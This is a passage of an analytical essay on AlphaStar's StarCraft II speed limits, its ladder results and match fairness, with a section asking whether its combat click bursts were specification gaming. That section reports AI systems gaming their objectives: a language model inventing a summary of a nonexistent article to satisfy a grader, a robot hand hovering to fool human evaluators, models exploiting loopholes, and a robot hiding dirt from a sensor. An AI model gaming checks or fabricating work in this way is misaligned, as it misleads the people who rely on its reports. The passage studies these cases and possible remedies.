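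The change mainly affected short bursts. The limit over five seconds fell by 56%, and critics had complained about bursts of about that length. An agent can still issue up to 264 commands in a minute, only 12% fewer than the 300 that the old rules permitted.

### How late AlphaStar reacts

AlphaStar's reactions are delayed for two reasons. First, about 110 milliseconds pass between the agent observing a frame and the game carrying out its response, because data takes time to travel and the neural network takes time to compute. Second, with every command the agent also chooses how long to wait before it observes the game again. This wait averages 370 milliseconds but can last several seconds, during which the agent receives no new information.

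Together these come to 480 milliseconds, compared with 350 for the December agents. AlphaStar usually reacts to a surprise in less than 480 milliseconds, because the surprise can come at any point during the wait. If every wait lasted exactly 370 milliseconds, an event would on average happen 185 milliseconds before the next observation, and AlphaStar would respond 295 milliseconds after the event. Real waits vary, and an event is more likely to fall in a long wait than in a short one, so the true average must be higher than 295 milliseconds, which is slower than the 250 milliseconds OpenAI gave as a typical human reaction time.

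Neither delay in AlphaStar's reactions is a fixed limit like the action cap, although Scientific American reported that DeepMind restricted the agent's reflexes before letting it play online. The 110-millisecond delay depends on the equipment, and the agent chooses how long to wait before looking at the game again. The game advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, so an agent that looked again at the next step could respond to an event within about 155 milliseconds. DeepMind published the distribution of waits for whole games but not for fights alone, where short waits would help most.

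### Why 22 actions in five seconds is not 264 APM

Multiplying 22 by the twelve five-second windows in a minute gives 264, but that is a count of AlphaStar's own commands. Actions per minute (APM) is the game's count, and Vinyals and colleagues call converting between the two "non-trivial". There are three complications:

- The game may count one command as up to three actions. Twenty-two commands could therefore appear as 66 actions in five seconds, or 792 APM.
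- Moving the camera uses up one of the 22 commands, according to DeepMind, but adds nothing to the game's count. If the agent moves its camera four times in five seconds, it has 18 commands left, worth at most 648 APM.
- The cap covers only non-duplicate actions. AlphaStar can mark a command for repetition, and the game may count every repeat even if the cap does not.

The third complication probably explains some of the agent's highest readings. The Zerg version of AlphaStar reached 1,192 APM, well above 792, and Zerg players often give the same production order many times in a row, as Serral did by holding down a key. But the paper does not give the time window used to measure these peaks, and a window much shorter than five seconds could also produce a reading above 792.

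### How fast AlphaStar and people played

The table compares AlphaStar with human players in the online games. The APM figures come from the preprint by Vinyals and colleagues, and the effective actions per minute (EPM) figures come from the published paper. The two sets are consistent, since no EPM value exceeds the matching APM value. A player exceeds the 99.9th percentile in only one measurement in a thousand.

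| Race | Player | APM: average | APM: 99.9th percentile | APM: maximum | EPM: average | EPM: 99.9th percentile | EPM: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 200 | 554 | 755 | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran | Humans | 260 | 789 | 890 | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 205 | 537 | 621 | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss | Humans | 234 | 907 | 1,814 | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 259 | 823 | 1,192 | 211 | 655 | 823 |
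| Zerg | Humans | 317 | 1,663 | 4,199 | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar's average actions per minute (APM) were lower than the human average for every race, but its average effective actions per minute (EPM), which exclude redundant commands, were 3% to 13% higher. The game classified about a third of people's counted actions as redundant, compared with 8% to 19% of AlphaStar's.

Vinyals and colleagues instead emphasise AlphaStar's peaks, which they describe as "substantially lower than those of humans". They were lower, but the human peaks are a poor standard. A peak of 4,166 EPM is 69 effective actions a second, which nobody can produce with separate key presses. The EPM filter removed nothing from the fastest Protoss reading, which is 1,814 in both counts. These peaks almost certainly come from held or rapid-fire keys, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a person can pick out wounded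 units in a battle.

Korzekwa's combat measurements set a stricter standard, since he could not confirm any useful human rate above 450 APM in fights. AlphaStar's 99.9th percentile is higher than that for all three races, even counting only effective actions. But those moments may have come outside combat, and Korzekwa found some evidence that they did. In the suspected AlphaStar replays from the summer of 2019, the fastest moments he saw reached about 380 APM and occurred outside combat. The previous December, the agent's peaks in combat had been close to 500 APM or higher.

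Korzekwa had analysed these replays less carefully than the earlier ones, and he wrote before DeepMind published its limits. His observations still suggest the new cap largely ended the kind of burst that decided the games against MaNa.

### Who decided that the limits were fair?

DeepMind developed the new rules in consultation with professional players and Blizzard employees. Vinyals and colleagues report that a professional player, TLO, approved AlphaStar's play under these rules, and they include his statement in the paper's methods section.

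TLO wrote that the agent felt very different from the one in the January show. He called its control "excellent and precise" but said it did not feel superhuman, "certainly not on a level that a human couldn't theoretically achieve". He found AlphaStar better than people in some ways and worse in others, and fair overall.

TLO was well qualified to make the comparison because he had lost five games to the first version and knew what it was like to face its attacks. But he had also advised DeepMind on how to avoid unfair advantages, and he was an author of the paper. His approval was therefore partly a judgment on his own advice, and it supported a result he shared credit for. The paper discloses both roles. It lists his affiliation as Team Liquid, his professional team, and he declared no competing interests.

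A person could "theoretically", in TLO's word, make any one of AlphaStar's moves, but it is harder to make 22 of them in five seconds without a mistake and then do it again in the next fight. TLO did not say whether he or anyone he knew could do that.

Two other professionals supported the new conditions in DeepMind's announcement. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer credited AlphaStar with "the reflexes and speed of the best pros". MaNa thought the action cap and the camera made the games compelling, though he still saw weaknesses in the agent. The paper thanks both men for their advice, so neither was completely independent of the project.

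Korzekwa thought the quality of the limits would depend on how DeepMind had used its advisers. He expected good limits if professionals had watched or played against the agent while DeepMind adjusted the numbers. He had less confidence in a number chosen just by thinking about it, because he had found it so hard to choose one himself. The paper does not explain how the consultations led to 22. It would have been stronger evidence if professionals who had no part in setting the limits had approved them after playing a series of games against the agent.

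### The anonymous games on Battle.net

From July 2019, AlphaStar played ranked games on Blizzard's European server. It faced only people who had agreed to take part, as most players had. The agent used anonymous accounts and had no information about who its opponents were. Blizzard's matchmaking system chose these opponents by skill, as it does for everyone.

AlphaStar played on four maps: Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy. Blizzard had changed the map pool a few weeks before the test, and AlphaStar had trained on only these four of the seven current maps. The restriction was fairly mild, since human players may also rule out up to three maps.

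DeepMind tested each race at three stages of training, over 360 games in total. The first agent had learned only by imitating people and played 30 games per race. The second had trained in the league for 27 days and played 60 per race. The third, AlphaStar Final, had trained for 44 days and played 30 per race. At each stage, a single network played all the games for a given race, whereas in December the professionals had faced a new agent in every game.

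AlphaStar Final achieved these results:

| Race | Match-making rating (MMR) | Ranked players below it | Games won out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 |

Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and rated above 99.8% of ranked players. About 90,000 people on the server had played enough to be ranked. On that count, roughly 60 of them rated higher than the Protoss agent and a little over 200 rated higher than the Zerg agent.

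DeepMind calculated the ratings itself. It used several accounts at once for the final agent, so Battle.net's own ratings could not follow a single player through all the games. The calculation used Blizzard's model of how ratings relate to results:

chance of winning ≈ Φ((own rating − opponent's rating) ÷ 568)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives a predicted 50% chance of winning when ratings are equal. DeepMind looked for the rating that best explained each agent's wins and losses. It checked the method on TLO's latest 200 games and got 6,334, almost the same as the 6,336 average Battle.net reported.

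The formula implies that each race's rating, based on thirty games, has a standard error of roughly 130 to 155 points, so a second set of games could easily have moved a rating by 100 points or more. The Protoss agent was probably stronger than the Zerg agent, but the order of the Terran and Zerg agents is uncertain.

TLO's own rating, 6,336, was higher than all three of AlphaStar's. By the formula, the Protoss agent would win about 46% of games against a player with that rating, the Terran agent 31% and the Zerg agent 19%. Before the paper came out, Korzekwa had estimated from players' reports that the agent won most of its games against Grandmasters but would not be the favourite in a rematch with TLO.

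The December agents had beaten TLO five times, but he was playing his second-best race, so the new cap may not explain the difference in results. AlphaStar also now had to use a camera and learn nine pairings of races instead of one. The online results show that an agent with about human speed could play at Grandmaster level, but not how much strength AlphaStar lost when DeepMind slowed it down.

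### How players recognised it

Blizzard and DeepMind announced the experiment on 10 July 2019, and players soon began looking for the agent. Lowko, a Dutch Master league player who streams his matches, became suspicious near the end of a game he won. His opponent had clearly lost but was lifting its buildings into the air and dropping workers into Lowko's base to fight. When Lowko watched the replay, he saw that his opponent had never used a control group.

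Others then checked their own replays for the same sign. Korzekwa counted dozens of replays from people who believed they had played AlphaStar. It isn't clear that anyone was certain during a game, but several accounts became widely known afterwards.

Players identified the midpoint agent after 50 games, so DeepMind stopped evaluating it while its rating was still rising. DeepMind spread the final agent's games over several accounts, partly to make the games harder to find.

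DeepMind wanted AlphaStar to play anonymously because people play differently when they know their opponent is a program. They may try a strange opening to see whether the program responds badly, or repeat a trick that worked for somebody else. MaNa had found such a trick in January, and one human team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row with a single plan. On Battle.net, a player faces the anonymous AlphaStar for one game and then meets someone else. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's test conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

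DeepMind tested AlphaStar's robustness against other programs. It trained agents to follow 17 chosen strategies, such as early flying units, and kept them out of AlphaStar's training league. AlphaStar did better against these agents as its training went on, so it was not just memorising its usual opponents. But none of the agents could study AlphaStar's habits and plan around them, as a person can. If a professional had played 20 games in a row against the same network, with time to study the replays, the games would have tested whether a person could exploit those habits, which the ladder games could not test.

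### What happened when DeepMind changed the cap

The *Nature* paper reports a test of different action caps, which DeepMind's January announcement lacked. DeepMind trained separate agents under seven limits and rated each agent by its games against a fixed set of opponents. The ratings use an Elo scale on which a program that never acts scores zero.

| Cap, relative to the published one | Commands in 5 seconds | Elo rating | Expected win rate of the 100% agent against it |
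|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | almost 100% |
| 10% | about 2 | 1,145 | 84% |
| 25% | about 5 | 1,419 | 62% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 50% |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | – |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 63% |
| No limit | – | 1,392 | 64% |

The last column comes from the paper's Elo formula, which works like the MMR formula but with 400 in place of 568. Its values are estimates because the agents in the table were rated on games against the fixed opponents, not each other.

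Halving the cap from 22 commands in five seconds to 11 lowered performance by only four Elo points. Vinyals and colleagues write that a tighter cap substantially reduces performance, which is true of the two tightest settings. The small drop at 11 commands suggests that the published agent did not depend on the top half of its allowance, and that DeepMind could have made the cap much harder to dispute while losing almost no strength.

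Even the agent that issued about two commands every five seconds (about 26 a minute) was far stronger than StarCraft II's Elite bot, which is rated 603 on the same scale. The formula gives the agent about a 91% chance of beating the bot. The Elite bot is not a strong opponent, but an agent that slow can hardly have been winning through speed.

Removing the speed limit lowered the agents' score by 148 points, which Vinyals and colleagues call unexpected. An agent with no limit can do everything a limited agent can, so its best possible play cannot be worse. The difference must have come from what the agents learned. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have learned more about controlling units precisely and less about using a range of strategies.

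The explanation makes sense for reinforcement learning, because if an agent can win many of its early games by clicking better, training will reinforce the clicking and the agent will get less practice at games that require planning. The choice of opponents is another possible cause. The unlimited agent practised largely against unlimited copies of itself, then was tested against agents trained under other conditions. Some of what it had learned may have been useful only against very fast opponents.

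The experiment had several limits:

- It used one map, Kairos Junction, and only Protoss against Protoss.
- The agents trained without the exploiters that search for weaknesses. Adding exploiters raised the standard agent from 1,540 to 1,824, so the agents in the table were well below what the full method could produce.
- Training lasted for 10 billion steps. At the speed that the paper gives for the main league, this would take a little over two days, compared with 44 days for AlphaStar Final.
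- The paper gives one rating for each cap. DeepMind estimated each rating from 11,000 games, which makes the measurement of a given agent precise, but a second training run under the same cap might have produced a stronger or weaker agent.
- The opponents were all programs.

The short training matters most for the looser caps. If fast agents learn unit control first and strategy later, they may not have learned the strategy after two days. With 44 days of training, they might have overtaken the slower agents.

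The experiment had no human opponents, which limits its relevance to the dispute about December. The 200% setting allows 44 commands in five seconds, close to the 50 that AlphaStar had against MaNa, and the extra speed did not help. But an opponent that can also give exact orders at high speed is much harder to overwhelm than MaNa was when three groups of Stalkers attacked him at once. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AlphaStar's learning did not need a loose cap, but weak evidence about how much extra speed helps against a person.

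### Had AlphaStar copied people's needless clicks?

The cap experiments are also relevant to Pietikäinen's theory of why the first limit was so generous. He thought AlphaStar had learned spam clicking, the human habit of issuing needless commands, from the replays it imitated. In Boing Boing's summary of his argument, a strict cap would have crippled the agent because the useless clicks would have used up its allowance. DeepMind would have had to raise the limit, and the agent would have found strategies that depended on superhuman bursts.

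The theory predicts that a strict cap should hurt an agent that has only imitated people, since it has not had a chance to unlearn their habits. DeepMind ran a test close to this. In the preprint, Vinyals and colleagues report games in which the imitation-trained agent played against itself under limits from 0% to 200% of the new cap. They found that the new cap of 22 commands in five seconds did not affect its performance.

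This counts against the theory, but the word "non-duplicate" means part of it could still be true. If the new cap ignores the repeated movement orders that Vinyals had described in January, copied spam clicks of that kind no longer count toward the agent's limit. DeepMind may have had the problem that Pietikäinen described and solved it by changing what it counted. The 2019 imitation agent also learned from a different setup than the 2018 one, and DeepMind did not publish the same test for the older agent.

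The final agent had lost most of the habit of issuing redundant actions, which made up a far smaller share of its actions than of human players' for every race. It may never have encountered some common human spam, because an AlphaStar command combines a selection with an order. MaNa's idle switching between groups, for example, has no obvious equivalent in that format.

DeepMind could also have dealt with needless clicks without a loose cap, by removing them from the replays before training or by giving the agent a small penalty for every command. Vinyals gave a simpler explanation for the first cap. He said DeepMind took its numbers from human statistics. Those statistics included people's needless clicks, so a cap based on them would be generous to an agent that made fewer of them.

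### Precision and selection

The new cap limits how many commands AlphaStar can give, but not how precise they are. The agent's 22nd command in five seconds is as precise as its first, and each can go to a different unit. Vinyals and colleagues concede that this makes its actions hard to compare with those of humans.

AlphaStar could also still select any set of its own units directly. A person may need several clicks to pick four wounded units out of a crowd, while AlphaStar could select them and send them away in one command. If the four needed different destinations, it had to issue four commands, so the cap did restrict the sort of individual unit control that MaNa had faced.

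DeepMind could have made precision depend on speed, for instance by adding a random error to the position of each click that grew with the number of recent commands. In a Team Liquid forum discussion where franzji (2019) had linked to a video about AlphaStar, another user similarly proposed setting the agent's APM below that of professionals and making its accuracy vary, so that it could rely less on tiny corrections in battle. The cap experiments suggest that the lower APM would have weakened AlphaStar only slightly, but nobody has published a test of the varying accuracy.

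A former Grandmaster player and coach thought this line of criticism was mistaken. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Korzekwa's article, he argued that skill at StarCraft is the ability to work out the right actions very quickly. A weak player needs seconds to find the next move, while a professional finds it in milliseconds because years of practice have made it instinctive. On this view, playing fast is mostly a matter of thinking fast, and AlphaStar showed what losing a fair fight would look like.

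He is right that speed of thought is part of the skill, and an action cap does not measure it separately. But his argument covers only choosing an action, not carrying it out. A professional who knows within a tenth of a second which Stalker to save still has to move the mouse to it and click, which AlphaStar did not have to do even after DeepMind rewrote the rules.

### Serral's games at BlizzCon

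At the start of November 2019, a few days after the paper appeared, AlphaStar played Serral at BlizzCon. According to a post in the forum discussion, which linked to tweets by TLO, the agent won four games to one in Zerg against Zerg matches, though another user thought that Protoss had been involved. A third user said that Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys.

Winning four out of five games against one of the best players in the world would be a better result than expected from AlphaStar's ladder ratings, especially for the Zerg agent, which had the lowest rating of the three. The human player's unfamiliar setup could explain much of the difference. Professionals use hotkeys by reflex, and a player who has to think about which key selects which group will be slower, giving AlphaStar the kind of speed advantage that the action cap was supposed to remove. The result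 is weak evidence about AlphaStar's strength because it comes from second-hand reports of five informal games.

TLO also discussed the agent on stage. According to the forum user who wanted stricter limits, TLO's main message was that AlphaStar became more strategic when its mechanical abilities were weaker, and that it had become more patient. This fits the finding that looser caps made agents worse, but the account is secondhand and TLO was a member of the project.

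Other users were less impressed. One had watched the longest released game between Terran and Zerg, and complained that the human player repeatedly lured the agent into the same kind of trap. He rated it a low or middling Grandmaster at best and was sure he could beat it with an unusual early attack. Another, who had seen the stage discussion, said that DeepMind should have talked more about the agent's limitations, because it had not mastered StarCraft II the way earlier programs had mastered chess and Go. By then the complaints in the discussion were about AlphaStar's decisions, and hardly anyone objected to its speed.

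## Were the click bursts a case of specification gaming?

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. DeepMind researchers wrote the article in April 2020, about six months after the company published its final AlphaStar results. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

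AlphaStar's bursts against MaNa look similar. The agent stayed within an action cap meant to keep its speed human, yet it fought faster than any person Korzekwa could find. But its reward came from winning, and it did win. Whether the definition applies depends partly on what counts as the specification. Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment as well as the reward. An action cap is part of the environment, so a gap in the cap can count as a mistake in the specification.

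### The public list of examples

Krakovna and colleagues drew on a public list of around 60 cases. A copy of that list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has entries up to 2021 but includes neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five. It does include another OpenAI project from 2019, in which agents playing hide-and-seek learned to ride on top of boxes.

The omission is weak evidence, because the list grew partly from public submissions. The post that introduced it, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, also limited it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". AlphaStar's bursts weren't clearly a hack, since professionals also rescue wounded Stalkers one at a time, only more slowly.

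Two entries on the list resemble the AlphaStar case. In one, an agent playing a pinball video game nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch, but never hard enough to trigger the tilt penalty for shaking the machine. The agent stayed within the limit on force but defeated the limit's purpose. In the other, a program called Eurisko won a fleet-design competition two years in a row by exploiting loopholes in the rules, for example by spending its whole budget on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. The list includes these victories as gaming even though Eurisko's objective, like AlphaStar's, was to win.

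### The cap as an optimisation problem

AlphaStar's task can be written as a maximisation with a constraint:

maximise the probability of winning, subject to N(t, w) ≤ B(w) for every starting time t

N(t, w) is the number of commands the agent issues in the w seconds after time t, and B(w) is the most it may issue in any w-second window. The December agents had four such limits, and the tightest was B(5) = 50.

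Suppose, to simplify, that each command adds something to the chance of winning, but each extra command in the same second adds a little less than the one before. The agent can then improve its plan by moving commands from seconds where they add little to seconds where they add more, until no such move helps. While a player is building an economy, a fourth command in the same second may add nothing, but in a fight between large armies, the twentieth may still save a unit. The best plan therefore puts far more commands into fights.

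A cap on the average rate over a window does not prevent bursts. An agent that issues all the commands allowed in a window of w seconds within a shorter interval of d seconds reaches w/d times the permitted average rate. If DeepMind had used only its 60-second limit of 300 commands, the agent could have issued all 300 in a five-second fight, at twelve times the average rate.

The limits over longer windows hardly restrained a single burst. An agent that issued 50 commands in a five-second fight could still issue more than 240 in the other 55 seconds of that minute without breaking any of the four limits. By Vinyals's rough figures, AlphaStar issued only about 100 commands a minute.

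This complicates Korzekwa's impression that the agent reserved much of its limited number of commands for the critical moment. The longest window was one minute, so five quiet minutes would have let AlphaStar issue no more commands afterwards than one quiet minute would. It left so much of its allowance unused that it may not have been saving commands at all, and may have acted slowly between fights because it had little to do.

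The calculation describes the best possible play, which training does not always find. For example, DeepMind's later agents with no cap were weaker than those with one. But the December rules did not discourage agents from learning to concentrate their commands in fights.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a person and an agent each make 240 actions in a minute that contains one five-second fight. The person makes 20 of those actions during the fight, and the agent makes 60. Half of the person's actions are redundant, both during the fight and outside it, while all of the agent's are useful.

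| Measurement | Person | Agent | Agent ÷ person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions in the minute | 240 | 240 | 1 |
| Useful actions in the minute | 120 | 240 | 2 |
| All actions in the fight | 20 | 60 | 3 |
| Useful actions in the fight | 10 | 60 | 6 |

Both players have an APM of 240, yet the agent makes six times as many useful actions when they matter most. Wasted actions account for a factor of two and timing for a factor of three. Effective actions per minute (EPM), averaged over the whole minute, would show only the difference in wasted actions, and a five-second count of all actions would show only the difference in timing.

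If each action is one command, the December cap would have blocked ten of the agent's 60 actions in the fight, leaving it with five times as many useful actions as the person. The later cap of 22 would have left it with 2.2 times as many.

### Why APM works better for people than for programs

APM is a proxy, something people measure because it is easier to count than what they care about. In a fight, they care about something closer to this:

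useful fight actions per minute = APM × share of actions spent in fights × share of those that are useful

APM is a reasonable guide to the left side of this equation as long as the two shares don't vary much between players. Among people they vary only within limits, because nearly everyone makes some needless clicks. Suppose, in another invented example, that people waste between 30% and 50% of their actions. A player with 400 APM then makes 200 to 280 useful actions a minute, and one with 200 APM makes 100 to 140, so APM ranks them correctly however much each wastes within that range. But a program that wastes nothing makes 300 useful actions a minute at 300 APM, which is more than the person with 400 APM makes.

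AlphaStar wasted some actions, though a smaller share than people do. But Korzekwa found no needless clicks in its combat bursts against MaNa, so APM understated its advantage most in the moments that decided games. APM can also mislead in comparisons between people, because rapid-fire keys like TLO's inflate it.

The same error affected the cap. DeepMind based its limits on human statistics, but the professionals in Korzekwa's sample reached 50 actions in five seconds mostly outside combat, such as when turning a batch of larvae into soldiers. The cap allowed AlphaStar to act at that rate while controlling Stalkers in a battle.

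### Gaming or good play?

The argument for calling the bursts specification gaming is that AlphaStar never exceeded the cap but still had a large speed advantage in combat, which the cap was supposed to prevent. The cap had helped make DeepMind's claim about better decisions believable.

DeepMind then cut the five-second allowance by more than half, which supports this view. If developers change a rule after seeing what an agent does with it, they probably did not intend the behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the flipped Lego block with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts, but nobody proposed changing the rules of Go because of it. DeepMind may, however, also have been responding to bad publicity when it cut the allowance.

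One argument against the label is that AlphaStar's reward was not a proxy, since DeepMind wanted an agent that won and rewarded it for winning. The Lego researchers, by contrast, rewarded height when they wanted stacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* uses the narrower term "reward hacking" for failures of this kind in reinforcement learning, where optimising a proxy reward can lead an agent away from what its users want. AlphaStar's bursts don't fit that description because they helped it win real games, and it neither crashed the game nor found a bug in the score.

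Any fault lay in a limit DeepMind had chosen, not in the agent, but the same is true of other cases of specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming in general to a misspecified task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm, and this explanation also covers the robot arm that flipped the block.

A better objection is that nobody had written down what the cap was for. The cap largely worked if DeepMind wanted to keep the agent's action counts within the human range, but it failed if DeepMind wanted the agent to fight no faster than a person could. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it. The bursts clearly scored highly. Whether they were unintended depends on the cap's purpose, and DeepMind's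 public claims fit the second, stricter purpose better.

Krakovna and colleagues also say that an agent exploiting a loophole is a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, because it has found a new way to achieve the objective it was set, but a problem for someone who wants the intended outcome. They place gaming and welcome surprises on one spectrum, and acknowledge that there is no objective way to tell them apart. AlphaStar was a test of learning methods, and by that standard its use of the cap was a success. But DeepMind also presented the matches as a comparison with human skill, and for that purpose the loophole in the cap mattered.

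On balance, the bursts are a mild case of specification gaming under the broad definition, with the gap in the speed limit rather than in the reward. They were also good StarCraft, so the same fight could lead some people to praise the agent and others to feel cheated.

### Does gaming require an agent to understand the rule?

AlphaStar had no information about the cap's purpose, though some critics' language suggested that it knew what the cap was for and found a way around it. Training favoured whatever won within the cap, and that is enough for specification gaming if the term is defined by outcomes.

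Researchers can use language models to study the other kind of case, in which a system can state a rule's purpose but still follow only its wording. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects (such as gold rings) as possible but also to comply with a user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of them. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama-3.1-70B gave the user exactly one. When asked separately whether the user wanted one object or more, it answered "more than one" every time.

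The request for "some" ruled out giving away nothing, just as AlphaStar's cap ruled out a 51st command, and both systems stopped close to the limit. Unlike AlphaStar, the language model could identify the purpose it was failing to meet. But the researchers had given it a conflicting goal, so the result does not show that models look for loopholes unprompted. Several other models, including the larger Qwen models, gave away more than one object in the same test.

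### Why a gap can matter more for a stronger agent

Krakovna and colleagues warn that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss, so a small mistake in the specification can matter more as algorithms improve. Earlier StarCraft bots had no action cap and still lost to professionals. Only an agent that already chose its fights well could use a loose cap to beat MaNa.

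Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a related pattern in language models. They built eight tasks in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, an assignment file was empty, and the model had information that the grader checked only whether every assignment had an answer of the right form. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of an article that did not exist. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the later model by training the earlier one further with reinforcement learning. The later model gamed the tasks 32% to 170% more often, depending on the pair.

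Part of that increase may reflect greater ability rather than a greater tendency to make up answers. Some of the earlier models struggled to make progress on the harder tasks, and a model has to get as far as submitting an answer before it can submit a made-up one. This makes the result more relevant to StarCraft, where the old bots also lacked the skill to benefit from their freedom.

### What each remedy can miss

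DeepMind used or could have used several ways to bring the agent's behaviour closer to the cap's purpose.

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter windows | Bursts that a longer average hides | Whether the actions are useful or difficult |
| Counting effective actions | The advantage of wasting less | How hard each action is; timing, if the window is long |
| A penalty for departing from human play | Habits that people do not have | Rare departures that win games |
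| Expert judgement | Advantages nobody thought to count | Whatever the expert does not notice or has a stake in |
| Blind tests | Play that strikes opponents as inhuman | Advantages that opponents cannot see |

Shorter windows help only if the command limit is low enough. A one-second limit that allowed for Serral's fastest stretch would have to permit ten commands, and an agent could use them on ten different Stalkers. Over five seconds that adds up to 50 commands, the same as the December cap. DeepMind's later rule kept the five-second window and lowered the limit to 22 commands, so AlphaStar could still use all of them in the first half of a window.

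Counting only effective actions would have shown how efficient the agent was, but someone would have to sort the effective commands from the redundant ones, which Korzekwa found difficult even with complete replays. A filter for redundant commands would still count targeting a Stalker the same as training a worker.

**A penalty for departing from human play** discourages unusual behaviour without forbidding it, so an agent will still learn bursts if they raise its chance of winning enough to outweigh the penalty. Because replays record commands rather than hand movements, an agent can imitate a person's commands without the physical effort of giving them. The December agents had begun by imitating human replays, and they still learned the bursts. A very large penalty would discourage an inventive move like AlphaGo's Move 37 as much as an impossible burst of clicks.

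In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) compares penalties with hard caps in a toy setting. A simulated robot on a five-by-five grid can carry each of four pieces of dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a cheap sensor cannot distinguish between the two. Trained on the sensor's reading alone, the robot hid two pieces and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty for hiding dirt and for still carrying a piece when time ran out. The new robot hid nothing and delivered two pieces, but it was still carrying a third at the end despite the penalty. It had also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not fully explain the improvement.

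Osei proves that in this grid, over any episode:

sensor gain = dirt delivered + penalised acts

A hard cap of K penalised acts would therefore guarantee, in every episode, that the robot delivered at least the sensor gain minus K, whereas a penalty only makes such acts less attractive. Osei did not train a robot under the cap, but the guarantee follows from the equation, which holds because the penalised acts account for the whole gap between the sensor gain and what the robot actually delivered.

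AlphaStar's cap was also a hard limit that held in every game, but it applied to the number of commands, and nobody had an equation linking that number to the agent's advantage over a person. DeepMind could guarantee that AlphaStar would issue no more than 50 commands in five seconds, but it couldn't guarantee that a person could have carried out the same 50.

**Expert judgement** can catch things that counts don't include, and TLO noticed the effect of the new camera by playing against it. But he had also advised DeepMind on the first cap, before anyone had seen how the agent would use it against a professional. Judgement becomes even less reliable if an agent trains on it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from human feedback, but instead learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding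 the object. AlphaStar had no opportunity to learn how to win TLO's approval, because it did not train on it.

Blind tests gave DeepMind a practical reason to choose a stricter cap. Korzekwa pointed out that if AlphaStar had played on the public ladder with the speed and accuracy it had shown against MaNa, it would probably have given itself away and spoiled the experiment. But opponents look for strange behavior, whether or not it is unfair. The players who identified AlphaStar relied on its lack of control groups, which was not an unfair advantage. An agent with perfect knowledge of its own units' health across the map could win without its opponent seeing why.

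Designers can also explain a rule's purpose in words, though not to AlphaStar, which could not read instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly told language models not to exploit particular features of a task, and in other tests let them give up if they could not complete it. Both measures substantially reduced gaming, but neither ended it. An instruction can describe a rule's purpose, which AlphaStar's numerical cap did not, but it does not guarantee compliance as the cap did.

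Shorter windows combined with a count of effective actions would reveal the whole sixfold difference in the worked example, but not that the agent never misses. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of Korzekwa's article expected the objections to continue after any fix. If the action count were fair, he could complain about the agent's perfect precision, and if DeepMind gave the agent a virtual mouse, he could complain that human eyes cannot take in the whole screen at once.

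## Can a fair match between a person and a program be defined?

Canaan and colleagues argue that no set of limits can make a match between a person and a program completely fair. They divide fairness into seven dimensions and conclude that only a system equivalent to a human could compete with a person on equal terms in all of them.

They start from a view common in sport, that a competition is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Giving chess players better pieces for lifting heavier weights would be unfair, but strength should decide a weightlifting contest. People therefore have to agree on what a game tests before they can judge whether a match is fair, and even players of the same game may disagree. For instance, some online games sell content that buyers can use against other players, which is controversial.

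### Seven kinds of inequality

The table applies the seven dimensions to OpenAI Five and to both versions of AlphaStar. *Human Ingenuity Beats AI’s Machine Precision* is the source for the December agents' practice, about 200 years of StarCraft each, or just over 10 million games.

| Dimension | What would have to match | OpenAI Five, April 2019 | AlphaStar, December 2018 | AlphaStar, October 2019 |
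|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side can observe, and in what form | List of values covering all visible units at once | List of all visible units on the map | Same kind of list, with little detail on enemies outside the camera view |
| Output | Actions, speed, precision and ways to communicate | One command per hero every 133 ms; reactions average 217 ms | Up to 50 commands in 5 seconds | Up to 22 non-duplicate commands in 5 seconds |
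| Experience | Time spent playing, and under which conditions | About 45,000 years of self-play | About 200 years per agent | 44-day training league |
| Knowledge | Access to what others have compiled about the game | Scripts for purchases and other tasks | Human replays | 971,000 human replays |
| Compute | Computing power | Eight times the training computation of August 2018 | Up to 14 days of league training | 384 specialised processors for training, one graphics card for play |
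| Psychological | Effects of fear, joy and fatigue | None | None | None |
| Common sense | Knowledge of the world outside the game | None built in | None built in | None built in |

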